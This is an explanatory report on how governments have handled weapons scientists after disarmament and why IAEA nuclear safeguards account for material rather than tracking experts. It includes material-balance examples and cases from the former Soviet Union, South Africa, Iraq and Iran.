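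Smithson reports that the main Soviet research institute for chemical weapons, GosNIIOKhT, had about 6,000 employees in four branches. The figures came from Vil Mirzayanov, a veteran of the Soviet chemical weapons complex who had revealed its work on new nerve agents. He separated scientists from other staff at two of the branches, which had 1,100 to 1,200 scientists among about 5,000 people. The factories that made the agents in bulk had their own workforces.

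| Programme | Core specialists | Wider group with relevant knowledge | Whole workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African nuclear | About 100 with skills specific to the programme | About 400 who worked on explosives or weapons | Larger, because 400 excludes uranium enrichment |
| Soviet nuclear | 2,000 with detailed design knowledge | 10,000–15,000 with some knowledge of production | 50,000 to 900,000, depending on the definition |
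| Soviet biological | 5,000 senior scientists | 15,000, including the senior scientists | 60,000–65,000 |
| Soviet chemical | 1,100–1,200 scientists at two branches of the main institute | About 6,000 at the main institute | Larger, because 6,000 excludes the factories |

These columns are not exactly comparable because each source defined its categories differently, but the core of each Soviet programme seems to have numbered in the low thousands. The figures show no sign that the Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear veterans than chemical or biological ones.

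The main difference is in how many people outside the programmes have relevant training. American universities awarded about 131,500 biology degrees in 2022. At that rate they would have produced more than five million graduates in forty years, although the true figure is lower because earlier classes were smaller. Fewer people have closely related specialist skills, but Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2022 that thousands had the skills to assemble a pandemic virus if someone identified one and published its genome. Esvelt was counting people with a laboratory skill, and the evidence on tacit knowledge gives some reason to distinguish them from people who have made a weapon.

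### Grants for former Soviet scientists

None of the three treaties required inspectors to track these people, so governments dealt with them in other ways. The most expensive effort followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. SIPRI reports that weapons scientists' salaries had fallen to the equivalent of a few tens of dollars a month, while employers abroad might offer several thousand. Staff in the nuclear cities of Arzamas and Chelyabinsk protested in 1993 after two months without pay.

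The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which pays former weapons scientists to do peaceful research. A similar centre opened in Ukraine. Both centres paid senior scientists about $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine.

It is uncertain how many of the intended scientists this reached. Officials at the centres estimated that the Soviet Union had employed 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, including missile specialists. About 6,500 of them worked on American-funded projects in 2000, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). That is 9% to 22% of the estimated total. The State Department could not independently check the scientists' weapons experience and relied on their governments to certify it.

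The grants also paid for only part of the scientists' time. Three-quarters of the senior scientists spent four and a half months or less on the projects that year, and auditors had no right to track what they did for the rest of it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, pointed out that most grant recipients in the 1990s still had jobs at institutes engaged in weapons work. The grants may have given scientists a reason not to emigrate, but they did not necessarily stop them from working on weapons.

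A parallel scheme run by the US Department of Energy had trouble even finding weapons scientists. The department said it had supported more than 16,770 people. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined the payment records of 97 projects and found that 54% of the 6,453 participants had claimed no weapons experience. Of the participants, 972 were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

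The figure of 54% may be too high, because participants described their own backgrounds and American officials said that the staff on one project had been told not to discuss weapons work. But some of the money clearly went to the wrong people. The leader of a project on microorganisms told visiting auditors that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on biological weapons, and the department then cancelled the project.

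The department's target also depended on an old count. It planned to reach 17,000 scientists a year by 2015, its share of the 60,000 experts whom the National Academy of Sciences had considered at risk in 1991. In 2006 the department acknowledged that the number of experts at risk had dropped to about 35,000, but it kept the target. By then Russia's economy had recovered, and a senior Russian nuclear official told the auditors that the country's scientists no longer posed a risk.

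### Visas, exit bans and an injunction

Governments could also keep scientists from working for a hostile government by controlling where they lived. In 1992 Congress set aside up to 750 immigrant visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced defence work. Russia could stop people who knew state secrets from leaving the country for up to five years after their last contact with those secrets, and could extend the ban case by case.

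A limit of 750 visas would have covered more than a third of the CIA's 2,000 weapon designers, but only a tiny part of the larger groups. The limit made sense only if Congress thought a few hundred people mattered much more than the rest, or if it did not want to admit more. The Russian rule applied to people who knew secrets, whatever their skills, so it could cover an administrator who had read a secret file but not a talented young physicist who had never worked on weapons.

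South Africa relied on secrecy laws and the courts. Many of its weapons staff lost their jobs in the early 1990s, with severance pay that averaged between 7 and 14 weeks' salary. In March 1994, sixteen of them threatened to reveal information about the programme to the highest bidder unless they received better terms, worth more than $1 million in total. Armscor, the state arms company, obtained an injunction that barred them from disclosing anything sensitive, and they dropped the threat. Some of them later told a University of Pretoria researcher that they had been bluffing, but they would have been unlikely to admit that the threat was serious.

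The government had not treated these people as especially dangerous before the threat. It gave them the same severance terms as other arms workers, and only 15.6% of those who lost their jobs had any retraining. A third of survey respondents did not report being briefed on what to keep secret, and the rest differed in the rules they remembered. Either officials thought the skills were less rare than the 16 had claimed, or they trusted the staff and the law to prevent leaks.

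That trust seems to have been mostly justified. The study rated the potential risk as moderate to high, because so many people had lost income and felt badly treated, but it found no evidence that any of the 400 had helped another country get the bomb. Only four respondents (3.4%) reported a foreign job offer related to nuclear work or armaments. But the survey could easily have missed others, because its contact list included just one person with an overseas address, and respondents named six more former colleagues who had worked abroad.

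### Sanctions and killings

Governments have also punished scientists who work for other states. On 6 July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on two research institutes and on seven Russians it accused of helping to develop chemical weapons. The UK government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny* links their work to epibatidine, which Britain says killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and to the Novichok nerve agents, one of which killed Dawn Sturgess in England in 2018.

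All seven held senior posts. Five worked at the Signal institute, including its director, his deputy and its chief scientist. A sixth, Vladimir Kondratyev, was a director at GosNIIOKhT, the institute that had developed Soviet chemical agents, and had co-written a paper on the toxicity of epibatidine. The European Union had acted three days earlier against six Russians, including a laboratory head at Signal, according to a summary of *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1541* (Sanctions Monitoring Board, Malta, 2026).

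These sanctions are poor evidence of how scarce weapons expertise is. The *Sanctions Notice* (2026) from Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, lists an asset freeze and a director disqualification for one of the two institutes. These penalties do not stop anyone from working in a Russian laboratory. Britain said it aimed to expose and deter the use of chemical weapons, and sanctions can serve that aim even if the people named are replaceable. The sanctions do show that outsiders can identify some weapons scientists by name, partly from the scientists' own published papers.

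During a twelve-day air campaign in June 2025, Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists, several of them in their homes. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that their deaths would set Iran's programme back by years. But David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament that strikes could not destroy knowledge that Iran had built up over decades.

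More than any other measure, the killings suggest that a government thought certain people were hard to replace, but they are weak evidence that it was right. Assassins had killed at least five Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, and Iran went on to enrich uranium to higher levels than before. Israel may also have wanted to frighten other scientists away from the work, which could succeed even if the dead had capable successors. Israel bombed enrichment plants in the same campaign, so it evidently did not expect killing the scientists to stop the programme on its own.

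### How scarce officials thought the skills were

The way officials divided grant money between the three fields is the clearest guide to what they believed. Smithson explains that the early grants favoured nuclear scientists because only a handful of countries had nuclear weapons expertise, whereas almost every country had people with degrees in medicine, microbiology or chemistry. This reasoning compared people who had worked on nuclear weapons with people who had only trained in the sciences behind chemical and biological weapons. A microbiology degree gives no experience of making weapons, and a government that wanted such experience in the 1990s had few places to find it outside the former Soviet Union.

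American officials gradually came to share this view. Between 1994 and 1999 the United States set aside only about $20 million for research projects with former biological weapons scientists. The projects supported more than 2,200 people, including over 745 senior scientists, about 15% of the 5,000 thought to pose a significant risk. State and Defense Department officials then reported that Iran and other countries had been trying harder since 1997 to obtain biological weapons expertise from the institutes. For 2000 to 2004 the US government planned to spend about $220 million, roughly half of it on moving scientists into civilian research.

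The change suggests that officials had begun to regard experienced biological weapons scientists as scarce, even though biologists in general were plentiful. But in 2001, after seven years of paying former weapons scientists, the State Department still lacked complete information on how many senior ones there were or where they worked.

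## Why nuclear safeguards measure material and do not track scientists

American officials drew up the first detailed plan for controlling nuclear weapons in early 1946. Nearly everyone who had helped to build one had worked on the same wartime project, so there were fewer experts to watch than there would ever be again. Even so, the planners proposed to control uranium rather than watch the experts.

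### Uranium before people

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected the obvious scheme, in which every country promises not to make bombs and inspectors check that it keeps its word. Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, headed the committee responsible for the report, and five consultants did most of the work: David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority; Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos; and three industrial executives.

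The consultants' main objection to relying on inspection alone was that countries would still compete. Each could still mine uranium, enrich it and make plutonium for peaceful purposes, and each would worry that its rivals were pulling ahead. Inspectors could not police that race by themselves, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (officially the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1946) describes inspection as "unworkable as a sole means of control". The consultants also doubted that able people would want a career of only policing others. In a covering letter to the report, Acheson's committee agreed that an agency with only police-like powers offered little hope.

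*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, keep surveying for new ones, and run the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. Countries and companies could get licences for safer work. This arrangement would make an inspector's job much easier, because a country mining uranium on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever it meant to do with the ore.

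The planners chose to control uranium because every atomic explosive starts from uranium or thorium. Oppenheimer and the other consultants counted knowledge, from pure theory to practical know-how, as part of the American monopoly, and warned that sharing any of it could speed up a rival's programme. But they expected the monopoly to be temporary, and Acheson's committee wanted to leave national and private research as free as possible. Expertise was as scarce in 1946 as it would ever be, yet the people designing the controls assumed that it would spread. This counts against the idea that nuclear control grew out of scarce expertise.

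The United States put a modified version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it, and international ownership never came about. Countries kept their own plants and eventually let inspectors check them. Acheson's consultants had thought a similar arrangement unworkable, but it kept the plan's focus on material.

### What states agreed to

After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, a committee of the IAEA's board negotiated a model for the safeguards agreements that treaty members without nuclear weapons had to sign. The model was published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 28, the objective of safeguards is the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful activities for use in nuclear explosives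 "or for purposes unknown", and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

Because paragraph 28 includes the words "for purposes unknown", inspectors do not have to prove that missing material is meant for a bomb. Suppose they find that ten kilograms of plutonium have left a store without a record. They can raise the alarm even if they cannot find out whether the plutonium is in a bomb factory or at the bottom of a waste tank. If they had to show that someone intended to build a bomb, they would need to read plans and question staff, and they would probably be too late.

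In *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, Bytchkov and Carlson trace the paragraph to a narrower draft that aimed only to measure how much material was missing. The negotiators preferred "detection of diversion" because inspectors could also detect diversion by other means. Even so, paragraph 29 gives accounting for material "fundamental importance" and treats seals and cameras as complementary. Under paragraph 30, the technical conclusion of the agency's work is a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each part of a plant, with the limits of accuracy for that amount.

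States agreed to this only with tight limits on how far inspectors could intrude. The agency must not hamper a country's economic development or interfere unduly in the running of its plants. It may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and if a government considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors have to study the drawings on the country's premises. A government can also object to individual inspectors, and by the early 1980s some governments were refusing all inspectors of certain nationalities.

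Commercial worries partly explain this. In a booklet on what safeguards could and could not do, the IAEA (1983) linked its secrecy rules to a fear among states without nuclear weapons that their industries might lose secrets to competitors in the nuclear powers, which did not have to admit inspectors. It also noted that inspectors have no right to search a country for unreported plants and cannot order a plant's staff to carry out any operation.

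In paragraph 33, the negotiators also exempted uranium in mines and ore processing from safeguards, although the planners of 1946 had put control of it first. The full procedures begin only when the uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich.

### Closing the balance

Accounting for nuclear material works much like an audit. The operator divides a plant into areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and keeps a running total. At least once a year the operator stops work, cleans out the equipment and measures everything that is there. Inspectors examine the records and make their own measurements of a random sample. The difference between the total in the books and the total on the scales is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

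*MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock*

Accounting for nuclear material is fairly easy at a power station, because the fuel comes in large assemblies that an inspector can count. One missing assembly would contain at most about half the plutonium that the International Atomic Energy Agency considers enough for a bomb. Accounting is harder at plants that handle material as powder, liquid or gas. These include reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium.

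The agency judges whether a discrepancy matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which making a bomb can't be ruled out. This amount includes material unavoidably lost in manufacturing, so it is larger than the amount in the finished weapon. A country with advanced techniques could make a bomb with less. The agency based how quickly inspectors must detect a loss on how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into bomb components.

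| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb components | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days if already metal | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days if already metal | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | About a year | One year |

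The conversion times come from the IAEA's booklet, and the detection goals come from *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). The agency can relax the goals in a country where it has concluded there is no undeclared material.

These figures are hard to apply at a large reprocessing plant. The plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan was designed to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1% of that is plutonium, so roughly 8,000 kilograms would pass through annually. The other figures in this example are invented.

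| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 |
| Receipts | 8,000 |
| Shipments | 7,900 |
| Stock according to the books | 300 |
| Closing stock as measured | 285 |
| Material unaccounted for | 15 |

A gap of 15 kilograms is nearly two significant quantities, but inspectors could not conclude much from it. Shirley Johnson, who had headed the agency's safeguards project at Rokkasho, pointed out in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2009) that a measurement uncertainty of 1% at such a plant comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. With an uncertainty that large, a gap of 15 kilograms is quite likely to appear even when nobody has taken anything.

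Inspectors therefore need a threshold, and the agency's advisers recommended a false-alarm rate below 5% and a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a real diversion. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, the threshold that gives 5% false alarms is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kilograms. To have a 95% chance of crossing it, a loss must be twice as large. This is where the agency's old formula for the smallest loss it could expect to detect came from:

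*E = 3.29 × measurement error × throughput = 3.29 × 1% × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg*

The same assumptions give the chance that one year's accounts would raise an alarm after losses of other sizes.

| Plutonium removed in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | About 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | About 33 | 95% |

A thief who took one bomb's worth would barely change the odds. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a similar calculation in 1990 and got 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. Better instruments would help only to a limited extent, since even at an error of 0.7%, which Johnson considered possible for Rokkasho, the standard deviation would be 56 kilograms.

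### The critics and their answer

Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and campaign group, has pressed this argument furthest. He complained that when the agency found it could not detect the loss of one significant quantity at the largest plants, it adopted a looser target based on what its instruments could do. It later dropped that target too, which Lyman thought might be a way to hide embarrassingly poor results. He also argued that after the attacks of September 2001 the agency should accept more false alarms to improve its chance of catching a real theft, just as passengers accept stricter airport searches.

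His other complaint is that inspectors take far too long to resolve a discrepancy. At a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, powder kept sticking inside the sealed boxes where staff handled it, and by 1994 the accounts were short by about 69 kilograms of plutonium. The operator could measure the stuck powder in place only to within about 15%, or some ten kilograms, so even if all the missing plutonium was in the boxes, the agency could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. Inspectors wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. It then took more than two years and $100 million to bring the figure below ten kilograms, although the goal is to detect a loss of this material within one month.

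Britain had a similar embarrassment in 2005, when the operator of the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield discovered that a broken pipe had leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The accounts had shown nothing odd for eight months, although the company had told an IAEA symposium four years earlier that its near-continuous accounting system was fully operational. The accountants still noticed the problem before the safety detectors picked it up.

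*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) collects these and other cases and concludes that governments should not allow more such plants until safeguards improve. None of the cases is a known theft, and in Japan and at Thorp the operators found most of the plutonium in the equipment or on the floor. But paragraph 28 calls for timely detection, and the cases show that inspectors could not have ruled out a theft in time.

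The agency's defenders reply that it has other checks besides accounting. Inspectors put seals on tanks and stores so that nobody can open them unnoticed, and cameras watch the ponds where used fuel cools. Inspectors also check the building against its design drawings, looking for pipes or doors that could let material leave without being measured. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in Germany, where inspectors copied readings from the chart recorders on 25 tanks. The charts belonged to the operator, but to fake one movement of liquid it would have had to fake several charts consistently.

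Checks like these work best if inspectors take part before construction begins. When the agency first inspected a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York in 1969, the plant was already running, and inspectors could do little except watch the operator's measurements and write them down. At Rokkasho, the design included features to help inspectors, as *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) describes.

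Kuperman and colleagues are not persuaded, because a reprocessing plant has so many pipes, valves and pumps that seals and cameras cannot cover most of them. At Rokkasho, the agency also shares a laboratory with the operator, which creates an opportunity for tampering. The IAEA admitted in 1983 that nobody could calculate how much seals and cameras add to the chance of detection. A government taking eight kilograms from a large plant surely runs a risk of detection well above 6%, but no one can say how far above.

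The critics are right that the agency cannot meet its own standard by measurement at the biggest plants, but there are few such plants. In the early 1980s, accounting could detect the loss of one significant quantity at all but one of the smaller plants then under safeguards that handled weapons-usable material in bulk. An Australian conference paper, *Revisiting the practices and technical objective of safeguards* (2010), questions whether accounting needs to be the standard, since it is only a means to the end set out in paragraph 28. The paper suggests fewer but more intrusive inspections. For example, the agency might announce the date of an inspection without naming the plant, so that every operator had to prepare.

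### A balance sheet for scientists

INFCIRC/153 does not explain why it leaves scientists out. The closest explanation is the IAEA's 1983 account of why governments had singled out nuclear material. The material was necessary for the most destructive weapons and, unlike poison gases or bacteria, was easy to detect and could be measured accurately. In the early years it was also scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries, so its spread was fairly easy to follow. The agency added that an international secretariat cannot judge what governments intend, and has to deal with facts that it can observe and, if possible, measure.

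Scientists meet hardly any of these conditions. An inspector could try to draw up a balance by taking the number of experts in a country, adding those who qualified or arrived, subtracting those who left or died, and comparing the result with a head count. The figures would balance, but they would not measure how far expertise had spread. A plant that ships a kilogram of plutonium has a kilogram less, whereas an engineer who teaches a colleague to build a centrifuge still knows how. Expertise also has no equivalent of the significant quantity used for nuclear material. One experienced designer might matter more than a hundred technicians, and official estimates of how many former Soviet scientists mattered varied enormously with the definition.

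Even a perfect count of nuclear specialists would not show what each was working on, and nearly all of them do peaceful work. By the end of 1982 the agency was safeguarding 143 power reactors, 177 research reactors and 55 plants that handled material in bulk, all staffed by people with at least some relevant skills. If 100 out of 100,000 such people secretly worked on weapons, a monitoring system with the 5% false-alarm rate that the agency accepts for plutonium would flag about 5,000 innocent people and at most 100 guilty ones. Inspectors can check a plutonium alarm by measuring again, but checking these alarms would mean investigating thousands of people's lives.

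Few governments would let foreign officials track their scientists. States that would not let a sensitive blueprint leave the country were unlikely to hand over personnel files, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to leave any country, including one's own. These objections are weaker when a government watches its own citizens than when an international body is given such powers. Russia, for instance, restricted the travel of people who knew state secrets.

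Safeguards measure material mainly because no one can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. A brilliant team without either has only a design, as Dobson and Selden did in 1967. An inspector who can account for all of this material has covered every possible team, including those nobody has heard of.

The argument for measuring material depends on knowing where all of it is. A country that builds a secret enrichment plant has to recruit specialists before it has any enriched uranium to measure, so tracking their movements could in principle give an earlier warning than accounting for material. Because safeguards did not track specialists, inspectors lacked that warning in Iraq, where it could have helped.

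### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In 1983 the IAEA was sure that it had little to fear from secret nuclear plants, and thought that national intelligence services would probably notice any significant one. It also defended its record in Iraq, whose reactor Israel had bombed in 1981, and said the country was meeting its safeguards obligations. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with exceptional powers found that Iraq had been running a large undeclared enrichment programme, partly at a site that safeguards inspectors had visited regularly.

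The agency had more success with measurement in North Korea the following year. The government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. Inspectors discovered that the declaration was incomplete by testing declared material, which they could do only because North Korea had let them into the right building.

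Once the board had confirmed that inspectors should look for undeclared work, the agency and its members had to decide which extra powers inspectors needed. They spent about three years studying the problem and two negotiating. In 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that each state can choose to sign.

The protocol covers much that the material balance leaves out. A state has to describe its uranium mines, which planners had wanted to put under international control half a century earlier, in 1946. It must also declare factories that make specialised equipment, such as gas centrifuge rotors. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if already at the site, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

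The Additional Protocol also covers research that involves no nuclear material. A government must declare the location and general nature of any such work on the fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls. For enrichment, reprocessing and some waste treatment, it must also make every reasonable effort to report private work. A university project that tests empty centrifuges may therefore come within safeguards before any uranium arrives. But the definition covers the production and processing of nuclear material, not the design of weapons, and it excludes theoretical and basic research. Dobson and Selden's calculations would have fallen outside it. Even for research that must be declared, the state need not list the people who work on it.

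In August 2004, six months after its protocol took effect, South Korea declared to the agency that its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. The amount was less than a hundred-thousandth of what a bomb needs, and no material balance would have revealed it.

Analysts at the agency's headquarters check declarations against other information, including scientific papers. The agency and its members wrote the Physical Model to guide them. The Australian paper *Revisiting the practices and technical objective of safeguards* explains that the model describes every stage by which raw uranium could become weapons material and lists the signs each stage would produce. A paper on the chemistry of dissolving reactor fuel might be one such sign, and an analyst can compare it with what the researchers' government has declared.

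This method also works without an Additional Protocol, as it did in Egypt, which has never signed one. In 2004 the agency showed Egyptian officials published work by current and former staff of the country's atomic energy authority. The papers suggested uranium experiments that Egypt had not reported, so inspectors went to check. Egypt had indeed failed to report some material and activities, which it blamed on a misunderstanding of its obligations. The scientists' names mattered only because they led inspectors to laboratories to visit and uranium to measure.

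Publications are an unreliable way to detect a secret weapons programme, because its scientists can stop publishing. Sometimes a lack of publications is a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn that they were probably working on a bomb.

According to Lyman, even the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not ensure the discovery of every undeclared activity. Once the agency concludes that a country has no hidden programme, it can reduce inspections at the declared plants, but Kuperman and colleagues doubt that it can be confident enough of that conclusion to justify doing so.

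### Asking for Fakhrizadeh

Inspectors regularly talk to plant staff and often learn from them. But neither INFCIRC/153 nor the Additional Protocol lets the agency compel anyone to answer questions or force a government to produce a particular person.

Iran took advantage of the International Atomic Energy Agency's limited authority to interview scientists. For years the agency wanted to interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior defence scientist whom it came to regard as the organiser of Iran's suspected weapons work. In February 2006 the agency's board called on Iran to give access to individuals, while acknowledging that this went beyond the formal requirements of Iran's safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. Iran still did not make Fakhrizadeh available, and the UN Security Council noted Iran's refusal when it froze his assets in 2007.

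The agency had to investigate without interviewing him, although he was the central witness. In December 2015 it concluded from documents, purchasing records, other interviews and intelligence from member states that Iran had made a co-ordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. This was a substantial finding, but it came twelve years after the work it described. An interview with him might have shortened the delay, although a loyal official could also have used it to mislead the agency.

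Iran had a reason for refusing besides concealment, which was to protect its scientists. The Security Council's list also named Fereydoon Abbasi, another defence scientist, who later ran the country's atomic energy organisation. In 2012 he suggested that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the IAEA. Assassins had already tried to kill him, and both he and Fakhrizadeh later died in attacks that Iran blamed on Israel. Nothing shows that the agency's inquiries led the killers to either man. But a government that expects its scientists to become targets will not willingly help outsiders identify them, which would hinder any system for tracking experts.

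### Inspectors in Iran in late 2026

By November 2026 the IAEA could no longer account for the material in Iran either. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and that Iran has not explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

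The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when the attacks began. At 60%, that stock would contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors have an opening figure for the material balance but cannot measure the closing stock. They have also lost what they call continuity of knowledge, the unbroken chain of seals, camera footage and records that lets them rely on an earlier measurement. If they return, they will have to find the uranium and measure it again, and any that is missing could have been buried, destroyed or hidden.

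Fighting has made this harder. Nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. In October the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. A month later, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, he asked only for "incremental steps" in his report, though he still called access critical.

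At the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and cited Grossi's view that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim. Iran also cited its security and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The United States was trying to buy from insiders some of the information that inspectors, without access, could no longer get by measurement.

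## How inspectors checked South Africa's and Libya's abandoned nuclear programmes

South Africa and Libya gave inspectors most of the access that Iran has refused. Both governments had decided to give up their nuclear weapons programmes and wanted other countries to believe it. But much of what the inspectors had to check was in the past. South Africa had dismantled its bombs before any inspector saw them, and Libya had bought equipment for a programme it abandoned early.

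Inspectors faced a harder measurement problem in South Africa than in Libya. VERTIC (2021), a London organisation that studies treaty verification, describes South Africa as the only case in which anyone has tried in practice to verify how much fissile material a country had made in an enrichment programme outside safeguards.

### An inventory without an explanation

President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling of South Africa's nuclear weapons in February 1990, when the country had six finished devices and the uranium core of a seventh. Technicians melted down the highly enriched uranium, and the arms company Armscor returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it. The last of it went back on 6 September 1991, eight weeks after South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect.

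In its first declaration, that October, the government listed hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium and did not mention bombs. It didn't have to, because a new member must declare the nuclear material it has but need not explain how it used that material in the past. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the declaration was complete, and a team of senior inspectors spent much of 1992 doing so.

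*South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the IAEA inspectors' report, shows how much a co-operative government can leave unsaid. Acting on information they had received, the inspectors asked to see Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert. They found a corrugated metal building, which officials said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took samples and correctly reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear explosive there, but they did not report the two shafts that South Africa had dug at the site in the 1970s for such tests. At Pelindaba, the corporation's main site, officials showed them Building 5000, an abandoned research building, without mentioning that scientists had used it in developing the country's first bomb.

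The inspectors also measured the declared uranium and confirmed the amounts. They found no evidence that anything was missing from the list, but their calculations for the two enrichment plants showed discrepancies.

### The uranium-235 balance

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb. An enrichment plant does not create any uranium-235. It sorts the uranium into a small amount of product that is rich in the isotope and a large amount of waste, called depleted uranium, that has lost much of it. Apart from small losses inside the equipment, the isotope must balance:

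*uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in waste*

Inspectors who know how much uranium went into a plant can estimate how much bomb material should have come out.

| | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 100,000 | 0.70% | 700 |
| Highly enriched product | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| Waste, as recorded | 99,600 | 0.30% | 299 |
| Unexplained | | | 41 |

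A 41-kilogram gap is more than one and a half times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. It could mean that the operator has hidden some of the product. But there is so much waste that an error of one hundredth of a percentage point in its measured uranium-235 content shifts the balance by about ten kilograms. If the waste actually contained 0.34% uranium-235 rather than 0.30%, all but about one kilogram of the gap would disappear.

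South Africa had this problem at both the pilot plant, which had made the uranium for the bombs, and a larger plant that made fuel for power stations. The pilot plant's managers had measured their product carefully, but they had no formal programme for checking measurements of the waste, because it was worth little. Managers had also been unwilling to interrupt production to measure the uranium inside the equipment. The agency did not publish the size of either gap.

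New measurements could not fully make up for poor ones taken years earlier, so the inspectors turned to the plants' records. A safeguards agreement requires operators to keep records for only five years, but fortunately many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The corporation first offered the pilot plant's operating records. The inspectors said these were not enough, and obtained the accounts, the history of uranium movements and the figures for electricity consumption since 1980.

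Enrichment takes electricity and running time, so the inspectors could use these to estimate how much the plant could have made. To make an extra 40 kilograms secretly, it would have had to run for longer or more efficiently than its records showed. This second check did not depend on the badly measured waste.

The inspectors went through many thousands of records and questioned the corporation's staff about particular periods when the plant was running or shut down. For example, it had produced no enriched uranium between August 1979 and July 1981 because of technical problems. The staff also supplied old technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant's unusual process. By the time of the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), these explanations had substantially reduced the gap at the pilot plant. The inspectors judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was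 consistent and that the declared stock matched what the plant could have produced.

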